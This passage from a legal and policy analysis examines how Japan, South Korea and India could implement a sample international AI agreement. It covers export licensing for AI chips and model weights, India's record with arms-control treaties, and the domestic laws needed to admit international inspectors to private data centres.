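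The controls also impose costs on industry. A reporter at the March 2023 press conference put China's share of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment at about 30 per cent. Nishimura replied that companies expected a limited effect overall. In its comments on the draft, CISTEC supported the controls but warned that exporters can hardly find out whether a machine will make chips for military use, especially since Chinese law restricts the release of such information. It also asked METI not to cut off spare parts and maintenance for machines that customers already owned.

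Critics also doubt that Japan makes these decisions itself. The United States tightened its controls in October 2022 and then called on Japan to act, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Tighter Semiconductor Export Controls to Take Effect in July* (2023). Nishimura denied that Japan was following the American measure and pointed out that the Japanese one applied to all regions. The two measures did differ, but METI listed other countries' recent controls among its reasons, and the timing is hard to explain without the American request.

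According to CISTEC, American law can require a US licence for products made in Japan with American technology, so Japanese companies must study American rules even when Japan has its own. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring equipment into their factories in China. A treaty with an agreed list would give Japan and South Korea more say than they have when the United States acts first, provided that the United States kept to the list.

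The two countries have also used these controls in a dispute with each other. In July 2019 Japan tightened licensing for three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea. METI restored the easier licences in March 2023 by revising notices, as Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Chip-Linked Export Controls against S. Korea* (2023) reports. A minister can therefore loosen a control as easily as tighten it. Other parties to an AI agreement would want a promise that licensing will stay in place, and in Japan such a promise needs the Diet's approval.

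### The export duty in the sample agreement

The quickest part to carry out would be licensing for chips.

| What leaves the country | Japan | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | METI ordinance | Strategic items notice, perhaps after a change to the decree |
| Weights sent to a chosen recipient | Cabinet order; doubtful under the present Act | Notice, probably with a change to the decree |
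| Weights published online | Would also need an end to the exemption for published technology | Same |
| Computing rented to foreigners | Cabinet order under Article 25(6) | Change to the list of services, then a notice; untested |

If METI published a draft entry for AI chips on 1 March 2027 and kept to the 2023 timetable, exporters would need licences from 23 June. If South Korea began the same day and moved at the pace of its 2024 Russia notice, its control would start on 21 May. Neither government would have to wait for ratification if it acted on security grounds.

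Japan would do better to amend Article 25 to cover model weights than to rely on a stretched reading of it. A clause covering the weights of any model above a threshold set by Cabinet order would be enough. The Diet could add the clause when it passes the other laws for the treaty, while the chip controls are already in force.

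## India's record with arms control treaties and export control regimes

India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would require it to disarm.

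India also argues that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states broke their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain. Arundhati Ghose's *Negotiating the CTBT* quotes Foreign Minister Pranab Mukherjee, who told the UN in 1995 that states with nuclear weapons were supposed to stop refining them and adding to their stocks, but that this balance "was never honoured". India's position has not softened. In October 2025 it told a General Assembly committee that there was "no question" of its joining the treaty as a non-nuclear state. According to *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, pressing India to join on those terms conflicts with the principle that states consent freely to treaties.

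Ghose represented India in the talks on the other treaty it refused, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. In Geneva that June, Ghose objected that the text was "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). The established powers could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and small laboratory experiments, so a ban on explosions would constrain them less than it would constrain a country that had tested once. Ghose added that India could not accept some countries relying on nuclear weapons for their security while denying others that right.

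Matters were made worse by a clause under which the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. In *Statement Re*, Foreign Minister Gujral (1996) complained to the lower house that this wording appeared on 28 June, after India had announced that it would not sign. He blamed the failure of the talks on the nuclear powers' wish to keep their "nuclear hegemony".

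After India blocked consensus on the CTBT in Geneva, the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. It is still not in force, and India is not the only obstacle. The United States and China were also among the states yet to ratify it in 2016, according to *CTBT at 20*, a review by the Indian defence institute IDSA.

India nevertheless follows the treaty's main rule, the ban on nuclear tests. It announced a moratorium after a series of tests in May 1998 and has not tested since. It was evidently willing to stop testing but did not want to be under an obligation to the five recognized nuclear powers to do so.

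### Whether an AI agreement would look unequal

Indian leaders mostly discuss AI governance as a question of access. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Modi said that governance also meant making the technology available to all, especially in the Global South, which was short of computing power, talent, data and money. Wider access was also a theme of the New Delhi Declaration a year later. Neither Modi's speech nor the declaration contains an objection to unequal duties, but neither was a response to a proposal for binding duties.

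India could easily repeat Ghose's objection, almost unchanged, against an AI agreement that let companies keep the models they had already trained but banned anyone from training new ones of the same strength. Like the NPT, such an agreement would divide states by what they had achieved before a certain date. American and Chinese developers would keep their lead, and Sarvam could never catch up.

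The sample agreement avoids this because every party has the same duties, and for now the reporting threshold mainly affects American developers. India would probably worry more about export licensing, because it buys its AI chips from abroad and a licensing rule lets the supplying countries influence how fast it can build data centres. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on AI chip exports to five countries to stop China from using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration tightens AI chip export rules to restrict China's access* (2026). India was apparently not one of the five, but its officials cannot be sure that future restrictions will leave it out.

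Negotiators could address much of this concern by promising chips to parties that follow the rules. They would also be wise not to name India as a country that must join before the treaty enters into force.

### The treaties India accepted

India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 3 September 1996, a week before it voted against the nuclear test ban treaty. The convention requires every party that owns chemical weapons to destroy them, including the United States and Russia. In 1997 India declared a stock of about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent, which it finished destroying in 2009.

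India was much slower to legislate than to ratify.

| Commitment | When it bound India or India ratified it | Statute | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Ratified 15 July 1974 | Weapons of mass destruction Act, 6 June 2005 | Nearly 31 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified 3 September 1996 (signed 14 January 1993) | Assent 26 August 2000 | Nearly 4 years |
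| The same | The same | Commencement 1 July 2005 | Nearly 9 years |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Adopted 28 April 2004 | Weapons of mass destruction Act, 6 June 2005 | 13 months |

India's delay in legislating for the Biological Weapons Convention is the least alarming, because the convention has no inspectors and sets no deadline for legislation. India relied on general laws until a 2005 Act made it a specific offence to make or transfer biological weapons.

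The chemical weapons delay is harder to excuse. According to NACWC, the Indian office responsible for the convention, the government created the office by executive resolution on 5 May 1997, six days after the convention entered into force. Officials could therefore collect information and begin destroying the state's own weapons without waiting for Parliament, but they had no convention offences with which to charge a private chemical company. After Parliament passed the implementing Act, the government took almost five years to bring it into force. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Parliament of India, 2000) shows that the government still left out sections 18 and 39.

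The executive resolution helps explain why India did not hurry to pass a law. India had an office that could answer letters from the convention's international organisation in The Hague, so the missing law was not very visible abroad. In October 2003 the convention's members agreed on a plan for every party to have its laws in place by November 2005, and India met that deadline four months early. Parliament later amended the law through the *Chemical Weapons Convention (Amendment) Act, 2012*, which let the government appoint central officials from outside the national office to enforce the original Act.

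An AI treaty could easily follow the same course, with an Indian office reporting to the other parties years before developers had a binding duty.

India's Parliament took only 13 months to pass a law implementing UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. India disliked that the resolution binds states whether or not they consent. Before the vote, its ambassador criticised the Security Council for acting as a legislature and said India would not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined. But the resolution placed no limits on India's own arsenal, and India had been a target of terrorism for decades, so it had little reason to delay.

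### Following the rules before joining the clubs

India's export controls show a third pattern, in which it adopts other countries' rules without a treaty and without a say in writing them. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), part of the commerce ministry, maintains the control list, known as SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). The DGFT's *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2026) dates the first, shorter list to 1995 and SCOMET itself to 2001.

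The summer of 2005 is the most revealing period. The weapons of mass destruction Act received assent on 6 June, and on 13 June the government issued the notification bringing the Chemical Weapons Convention Act into force. On 15 July the trade directorate's *Amendments to the list of (SCOMET) as given in Appendix 3* (DGFT, 2005) revised the entries for nuclear-related equipment. Three days later, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh and President George W. Bush announced in Washington that the United States would work towards full civil nuclear cooperation with India. In return, India promised to follow the guidelines of two export control regimes it did not belong to.

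In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear trade, exempted India from the requirement that a buyer place all its nuclear sites under international safeguards. In 2010 India's Parliament strengthened the legal basis for export controls by adding Chapter IVA, which covers listed goods, services and technology, to the Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act.

India later joined three export control regimes: the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. The government had again prepared in advance, putting the defence ministry in charge of licences for the munitions category of its export control list in April 2017, nearly eight months before Wassenaar admitted India.

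The Nuclear Suppliers Group has still not admitted India, which applied in 2016. The group decides by consensus, and China objects to admitting a country outside the NPT. India nevertheless keeps its export control list in line with the group's. Slovakia was one of the governments that offered India support during a visit by Modi in June 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

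Staying outside the NPT has disadvantaged India even since the 2008 exemption. Dutta (2026), in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*, attributes uranium exporters' long-standing caution to India's absence from the treaty.

### AI chips are already on the list

India has required a licence to export powerful AI chips since 23 October 2025, so an AI agreement could build on existing controls. On 23 September 2025, the trade directorate filled the previously empty Category 7 of SCOMET, India's export control list, with emerging technologies. These include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and, in entry 7A302, advanced chips. *SCOMET Update* (Majumder and Srivastava, 2025) gives AI chips as the example for that entry. Entry 7A402 covers computers that contain them.

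The *SCOMET List* (2025), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, defines a controlled chip by its "total processing performance", which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 6,000 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800.

The list's worked example wrongly gives 300 trillion operations at 16 bits as enough to reach India's threshold of 6,000, when 300 times 16 is 4,800. The figure of 300 probably comes from an American rule with a threshold of 4,800. The mistake matters for Nvidia's older A100, which performs 312 trillion such operations and scores 4,992, below India's threshold but above the example. An exporter should be safe in relying on the formula, but the directorate ought to correct the example before someone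 has to argue about it in court, as the makers of spray dryers had to in Japan.

The government can change the list by notification, without a vote in Parliament. The Category 7 notification took effect 30 days after the directorate issued it. ELP's *SCOMET Update 2025* (2025) describes the delay as transition time for businesses. Japan gave about twice as much notice for its chipmaking equipment controls, and South Korea gave far less for its Russia controls. India's notice period does not include the time officials spent preparing the list, so a new control would take longer than 30 days from the first proposal.

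The directorate uses similar notifications for ordinary trade policy. In July 2026 it banned imports of goods made with forced labour, again with 30 days' notice and after approval from the commerce minister, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre bans imports of goods made with forced labour* (2026). In November it prohibited exports of black mass, the metal-rich powder recyclers get from old batteries, according to ITLN's *DGFT prohibits export of lithium-ion battery black mass* (2026).

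Category 7 has no entry for model weights. The directorate could probably add one by notification, because the handbook's definition of technology includes information embodied in software that someone could use to develop or produce other software. That describes the weights of a good coding model fairly well, but a developer could still argue in court that a general-purpose model has too little to do with weapons. If the directorate issued the entry on 1 March 2027 with the usual notice, exporters would need licences from 31 March. Japan's Act is narrower than the Indian definition and covers only technology for listed goods.

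As in Japan and South Korea, export controls would not cover model weights that a company has published online, because India's control list exempts software and technology in the public domain. The government might be able to require a licence before an Indian data centre rents chips to a foreign laboratory, since Chapter IVA covers services as well as goods, but it would need to add the service to the list.

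An exporter applies to the directorate, and a committee of several ministries reviews most applications for new exports. Its members have 30 days to comment, and it normally meets once a month. The committee already weighs India's treaty obligations, so it would consider an AI agreement as soon as India joined. The fine for an unlicensed export can reach five times the value of the goods. The directorate can also cancel the code that a company needs to import or export, which would hurt an Indian developer that depends on imported chips.

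The Government of India's *Notification No. 38* (2011) requires companies that manufacture, process or use listed items to get permission before they agree to foreign site visits. Because the chips are now listed, a data centre that uses H100s may need that permission too, which AI negotiators may not expect.

### What the record suggests about AI

One reading of this history is that India accepts binding commitments quickly when they bring it status and technology. The best evidence is the burst of activity just before the Washington announcement in 2005. The 2003 chemical weapons plan may explain part of that timing, but it does not explain the export list. India then spent more than a decade aligning its controls with the rules of regimes whose members would decide whether to admit it. On this reading, governments that want India in an AI agreement should offer it chips and a seat on whatever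 body sets the thresholds.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not fit this account well. India was a founding party with full rights from the start, yet it took nearly nine years after ratification to bring its implementing law into force. Already having the status may even have removed the reason to hurry. The reward also has to be worth what India would have to give up. India has wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group for ten years but has not considered giving up its nuclear weapons to get in.

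Others would say that nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. India refused the NPT with a nuclear-armed China on its border, and later a nuclear-armed Pakistan. Having to report a company's training run does not leave the country exposed, because the run is not a deterrent. The ranking of AI developers changes within months, so an agreement need not contain anything as permanent as the NPT's 1967 cutoff date. India's government also wants foreign investment, foreign chips and customers abroad for its AI industry, which gives it reasons to cooperate that it did not have in 1968.

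This argument is convincing for civilian AI but much weaker for military systems. In December 2023, India was one of four states that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 states supported. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views, but India preferred to leave the subject to the consensus-based talks in Geneva.

The nuclear record is therefore most useful for predicting which terms India would reject. India would probably accept the chip controls it already has and a reporting threshold that applied to everyone. It would resist a rule that froze the present ranking of countries or let outsiders stop a military training run, so its negotiators would very likely ask for the sample agreement to include an exception for defence. The United States and China would probably want the same exception, and India could accept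 it as long as it applied equally to all three.

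## Admitting international inspectors in the three countries

Under the sample agreement, Japan, South Korea and India would have to admit international inspectors, and each would need a domestic law to let them enter private data centres. All three countries already admit inspectors to chemical plants and nuclear sites, so an AI law could copy much of its wording from the laws that govern those visits.

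Two organisations carry out most of these inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that chemical companies are not making weapons, and it carried out 241 industry inspections worldwide in 2019. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, under arrangements known as safeguards. It conducts about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year.

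### What the statute must contain

A law that admits foreign inspectors has to settle six matters:

1. **Places.** Which premises may inspectors enter, and do these include companies that hold no licence?
2. **Escorts.** Which national officials go with them?
3. **Evidence.** What may they read, copy or photograph, and whom may they question?
4. **Immunity.** How far are they safe from arrest and lawsuits over their work? Without immunity, a company could halt an inspection by suing the inspector.
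5. **Secrecy.** Who must protect trade secrets, and who pays if they leak?
6. **Refusal.** What is the penalty, and can anyone enter by force?

Immunity makes secrecy harder to enforce because prosecutors cannot charge a fully immune inspector with selling a company's trade secret unless the international organisation waives the immunity. A sensible statute would let the company claim compensation from its own government, which could then claim against the organisation.

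The table applies the checklist to Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) and reactor regulation law, and to India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act.

| | Japan, chemical | Japan, nuclear | India, chemical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | Sites handling toxic chemicals, and others the OPCW designates (Article 30) | Sites using controlled material, and others the IAEA designates (Article 68) | Inspection sites under the convention (Chapter V) |
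| Escorts | METI official, sometimes with a Foreign Ministry official | Official of the nuclear regulator or, on some visits, a designated body's inspector | Indian enforcement officer has a right to go along |
| Evidence | Documents, photographs, questions, samples | Documents and samples; questions only at sites using controlled material | Photographs, samples and other rights under the convention |
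| Immunity | From the convention | From the safeguards agreement | Written into the Act |
| Secrecy | Convention's rules | Safeguards agreement's rules | Convention's rules; samples stay in India |
| Refusal | Fine of up to 300,000 yen (Article 45) | Fine of up to 1 million yen (Article 80) | One year to life in prison, and a fine (section 45) |

### Japan's escorts and their identity cards

Japan's chemical weapons law took effect on 5 May 1995, less than seven weeks after a religious cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Its chapter on international inspections took effect on 29 April 1997, the day the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, so the powers were in place before the first inspector could ask to use them.

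The escort carries METI's *Certificate for Attending Inspections by an International Organisation* (2023), a card that identifies the holder in English as a member of the Japanese escort team. The back sets out the inspectors' powers and the fine for refusing them, so a plant manager can check both at the gate. Under Article 30(3), the escort must try to make the inspection run smoothly and keep it within the convention. An escort who thinks the inspectors are asking for too much can object on the spot.

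METI's outline of chemical inspections gives the timetable. For the more sensitive of the chemicals made in ordinary industry, the OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before the team enters Japan. The company has up to three hours to brief the team, which can then stay on site for up to 96 hours. For less sensitive chemicals, the OPCW gives at least 120 hours' notice and the team has 24 hours on site. In both cases, the inspectors write a preliminary report within a day of finishing. Japanese officials may visit the plant beforehand to help the company prepare.

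Two further powers in Japan's chemical weapons law would be useful for AI. Article 31 lets inspectors fit seals or monitoring devices at a licensed manufacturer's plant. Article 32 lets the minister require reports from companies when the OPCW asks Japan for an explanation, so the OPCW can get answers after its inspectors have left.

The reactor law has a similar structure but gives inspectors fewer powers in some locations. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access beyond the sites a country has declared, inspectors may enter any place the agency designates within the protocol's limits. The Government of Japan's English translation of Article 68(8) lets them examine documents and request samples there, but unlike the provision for declared users, it does not mention questioning people. An AI statute modeled on Article 68(8) would let inspectors read training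 logs but not question engineers about them.

Japan also lets a body outside government do some inspection work. The Nuclear Material Control Center, a public-interest foundation, had about 170 officers and staff in 2022 and carried out safeguards inspections at about 300 nuclear sites for the regulator. It handles standard inspections that leave no room for discretion. The AI Safety Institute could count chips in the same way and leave any dispute to officials.

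Both Japanese laws cover the state's own sites. The chemical weapons law applies to the government as well as to companies, and inspectors can enter the one national laboratory that is allowed to make listed chemicals for protective research. The head of the body responsible for that laboratory, rather than METI's minister, appoints the official who attends the inspection. A military data centre could have the same arrangement if the sample agreement covered it.

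### South Korea's laser laboratory

South Korea's main chemical weapons statute, a 2006 Act, also covers biological weapons. According to a United Nations table of national laws, its Article 4(2) bans making either kind of weapon. OPCW teams visit Korean chemical plants. IAEA teams visit Korean reactors and get technical help from Korean inspectors stationed near them. Article 98 of the Nuclear Safety Act lets the country's own nuclear regulator demand reports and carry out inspections.

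South Korea's Nuclear Safety Act has a category called "internationally controlled materials". A regulation made by the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission lists what belongs in it, including reactors, fuel factories and uranium enrichment plants, so the Commission can update the list without a vote in the National Assembly. An AI law could define an internationally controlled data centre in the same way and leave the minimum number of chips to a regulation.

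The existing power would also help little, since the list cannot be read to cover a building full of Nvidia chips. Even nuclear inspectors can have trouble getting into undeclared sites. In 2000 scientists at a South Korean state research institute used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium without telling the IAEA, in one case to 77 per cent, not far below weapons grade. The agency later asked to visit the institute's laser laboratory, but South Korea refused. The Additional Protocol was not yet in force then. It took effect in February 2004, and the government disclosed the experiments that August.

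The amount was tiny, and the IAEA found no sign that the work had continued. But inspectors would not have learned of the work by visiting only declared sites. An AI inspectorate that could enter only the data centres on a government's list would have the same weakness.

South Korea has also kept a secret from the public while admitting inspectors. By most accounts it owned chemical weapons, which it finished destroying under OPCW supervision in 2008. The OPCW's public reports never named the country, calling it only "a State Party", but inspectors still counted the weapons. A state can therefore keep an embarrassing fact out of public reports without hiding it from inspectors.

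### India's limits on samples and access

Section 3 of India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000 gives the convention articles printed in the Act's Schedule the force of law, even where other Indian laws conflict with them. The government can amend the Schedule by notification when the convention changes. Giving treaty text the force of law saves Parliament from rewriting each rule, but it works well only if the text is precise enough for a company to follow.

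The Government of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act* punishes obstruction far more severely than Japanese law does. Anyone who delays an inspection team faces at least a year in prison and possibly life, along with a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about 1,000 dollars). A prosecutor would probably hesitate to bring that charge against a manager who kept inspectors waiting for an afternoon, and the fine would be trivial for a large company. A heavy fine on the company would be easier to use. NACWC, the Indian office for the convention, tells every plant subject to inspection that it must cooperate.

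The inspection chapter also forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside India. This prevents foreign scientists from studying an Indian company's products at length, but a disputed result needs a second laboratory that both sides trust, and the accusing country may not trust one in India. The US Senate had already attached the same condition when it approved the convention in 1997.

Under section 4, the Indian government may refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it thinks the visit would harm national security or India's economic interests. A similar clause in an AI Act would be much too broad, because an inspection of almost any large data centre affects someone's economic interests. If India insisted on an exception, the exception should cover only national security and require the government to offer other evidence in place of the visit.

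Nuclear inspectors have access to fewer places in India than in Japan or South Korea. Naito's *IAEA Safeguards and the Domestic Safeguards System* (2006) contrasts Japan, where safeguards cover all nuclear material, with countries such as India, where they cover only particular supplies and sites. India signed a broader agreement in 2009 but still chooses which sites to list as civilian. By the end of 2014 it had put 14 power reactors under safeguards but kept its military programme outside them. India's Additional Protocol does not give the IAEA the access to undeclared places that Japan and South Korea accept.

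The reactors on India's list belonged to the state, so the government could admit inspectors to its own property. Parliament opened nuclear power to private companies only in December 2025. Most large data centres are already privately owned, so the chemical weapons Act is the better Indian model for AI.

### Searches without a warrant

Article 35 of Japan's Constitution protects people's homes, papers and belongings from entry, search and seizure without a judge's warrant. In the Kawasaki case of 22 November 1972, the Supreme Court decided how far this protection applies to officials who are not police. A shopkeeper had refused to let tax officials examine his business records, and prosecutors charged him with obstructing the inspection. He argued that the officials needed a warrant.

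The court upheld his conviction. It said that Article 35 can apply to procedures that are not criminal, but that this inspection needed no warrant. The officials wanted to assess tax, not to gather evidence of a crime. The law did not let them force their way in, and the only pressure it put on the shopkeeper was the threat of a penalty. The court also thought the inspection necessary for fair taxation and reasonable in its methods.

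Japan's chemical and nuclear laws fit this ruling closely, because they punish refusal but do not let inspectors enter by force. Both also state that domestic inspectors' powers are not for criminal investigation. An AI statute written the same way should survive a challenge. If the Diet wanted to allow forced entry as a last resort, it could require a judge's permission, as it did in 2007 for child welfare officials whom parents refuse to let in.

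The text of South Korea's Constitution is stricter. Article 16 protects the home, and Article 12 requires a warrant for searches and seizures, issued by a judge at a prosecutor's request. In 2002 the Constitutional Court nevertheless allowed officials to remove illegal game machines without a warrant, because urgent administrative action would often be useless if officials had to wait for one. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Korea accepted customs officers' warrantless opening of an international parcel containing methamphetamine, because the officers were doing a routine customs check, not searching for evidence against a suspect.

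A visit to count chips is more like a customs check than a police search, so a Korean court would probably accept it without a warrant. That would change if prosecutors asked the inspectors to look for evidence against a particular developer. Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice. An AI Act should set a shorter period for these visits, because otherwise an operator given two days' notice could object that it was too short.

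India has no general constitutional rule that officials need a warrant to search. Its Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in *Puttaswamy v Union of India* in August 2017, and the state can now intrude on it only under a law, for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to that purpose. An earlier case, *District Registrar v Canara Bank* (2004), is closer to an AI inspection. The Court struck down an Andhra Pradesh law that let officials authorise anyone to enter private premises and take documents in a search for unpaid stamp duty, because the law gave too little guidance on who could be authorised and when.

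A clause in an Indian AI Act letting "any person designated by the inspectorate" examine "any record" would be open to the same challenge. Parliament could avoid it by specifying the kinds of record, requiring written reasons and excluding customers' files. Data centres store many such files, and the customers have their own privacy interests in them.

Article 20(3) of India's Constitution protects anyone accused of an offence from having to testify against themselves. It does not excuse a company from handing over its electricity records, but an engineer whom police already suspected of hiding a training run could refuse to answer an inspector's questions. A statute could keep such interviews useful by barring prosecutors from using an engineer's answers against that engineer.

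### What AI inspectors would want to see

Recent proposals involve more than site visits. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft treaty under which groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, could operate only in monitored facilities. The same year, Mauricio Baker and colleagues considered several ways of checking compliance with an agreement, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistle-blowers.

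A device that inspectors leave in the building needs its own legal basis. Japan's Article 31 would be a good starting point, because it also forbids removing or damaging what inspectors install. The AI clause would need to add limits on what the device may record, because it could collect information about the company's customers, which a seal on a chemical drum cannot.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a private data centre with 30,000 H100s has carried out the 96-day training run described earlier. Much of the evidence is fairly harmless to disclose. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so 30,000 would draw up to 21 megawatts and use up to about 48 million kilowatt-hours over the run. Electricity meter readings could therefore disprove an operator's claim that the chips stood idle. Inspectors could also count the chips, copy their serial numbers and read the log of which jobs ran and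 when.

A thief could carry the model itself out on a pocket drive, because a model with 105 billion parameters takes up 210 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The inspection rules should let the team copy serial numbers, electricity readings and job times, but let it read code only on the operator's own screens. Nobody should connect a private storage device to a machine that holds model weights. The right to take photographs, which poses little risk at a chemical plant, would also need a limit, because a photograph of a screen can capture code.

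Uranium enrichment raised a similar problem in the early 1980s. Companies did not want visitors studying their centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich it, but the IAEA needed to know what the plants were producing. Japan and other countries with such plants agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at two hours' notice, with an escort and along set routes. Inspectors could look for suspicious changes in the pipework without taking a machine apart. A set route through a data centre could pass the network equipment, whose cabling gives a good idea of whether the chips can work together on one large model.

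The chemical convention's rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand at a site in another, would suit AI less well. They let the host log off its computers to protect secrets, which in a data centre would prevent inspectors from seeing what the computers were doing. They also bar nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the inspection team. If the United States demanded an inspection of a Korean data centre, the team could include neither Americans nor Koreans, and the inspectorate might struggle to find enough people who understood the machines.

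### The visit in Japan

At present, international inspectors could enter a Japanese data centre only at the operator's invitation. Article 30 of Japan's chemical weapons law mentions "other places", but only for checking compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The planned AI bill may let Japanese officials inspect providers, and lawmakers might be tempted to admit international inspectors under the same power.

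Japan probably could not admit international inspectors under its existing inspection laws, which normally give the right of entry to a ministry's own employees, who must show an identity card. The government could not easily make the inspectors its employees, because its legal office has held since 1953 that officials who exercise public authority must be Japanese nationals. A Japanese official could enter alone and report to the international inspectorate, but the inspectorate would then have to trust the government it was supposed to be checking.

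If the Diet copied Article 30 into an AI law, the minister responsible would receive the notice and appoint an escort, who could bring a technician from the AI Safety Institute. The team could copy the records listed above. An operator that refused entry would commit an offence but could still keep the inspectors out. If the fine matched the one in the chemical law, it would be about 1,900 dollars, less than the cost of two minutes of the training run. The Diet would have to set a far higher fine, and a commitment to report every refusal to the other parties might worry a large company more than either fine.

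### The visit in South Korea

Korean officials can enter an AI company's premises under the AI Basic Act, but a foreign team would have no right to accompany them. Unlike Japan, South Korea can appoint foreign nationals as public officials, except in work involving national security or state secrets, so a minister could in theory hire an international inspector for the day. But the inspector would take orders from a Korean minister, which would defeat the purpose of an international inspection. A large AI cluster might well also fall under the security exception.

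The Assembly would do better to add an article on international inspections to the AI Basic Act. The Minister of Science and ICT would authorise each visit, and officials from the ministry and the Korean AI Safety Institute would escort the team. The article should cover data centre operators as well as AI businesses, because an operator that only rents out chips may hold the electricity records and control access to the site. It should also make refusing an inspection an offence in itself, because the chips may be running a different workload by the time a company receives a corrective order.

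### The visit in India

Of the three countries, India has the least domestic inspection authority for international inspectors to draw on, because no Indian AI regulator has the power to inspect. An order for training logs under the Information Technology Act would not give a foreign inspector access to the site. Even an invited visit may need the trade directorate's permission, because the site holds chips on the export-control list.

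Under an AI Act based on the chemical weapons law, a national office would receive the notice and an enforcement officer would accompany the inspection team to represent India. If the operator refused, the officer could seek a search warrant and carry out the search, as section 22 of the chemical law provides. This division is useful because Indian officials would use any force needed, and the international inspectors would only examine what they found. The Act could grant the inspectors immunity, but it would be quicker to issue a notification under a 1947 statute on United Nations privileges, since the government can extend that statute to other international organisations.

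The rule on samples would cause the most trouble. If Parliament applied it to data, the team could not take a copy of the job log out of India for the inspectorate to compare with logs from the developer's data centres in other countries. A developer that split one large run between Hyderabad and Singapore might then go undetected in both. To avoid this, the inspectorate could keep a sealed computer in India, analyse the log on it and send out only the number of operations.
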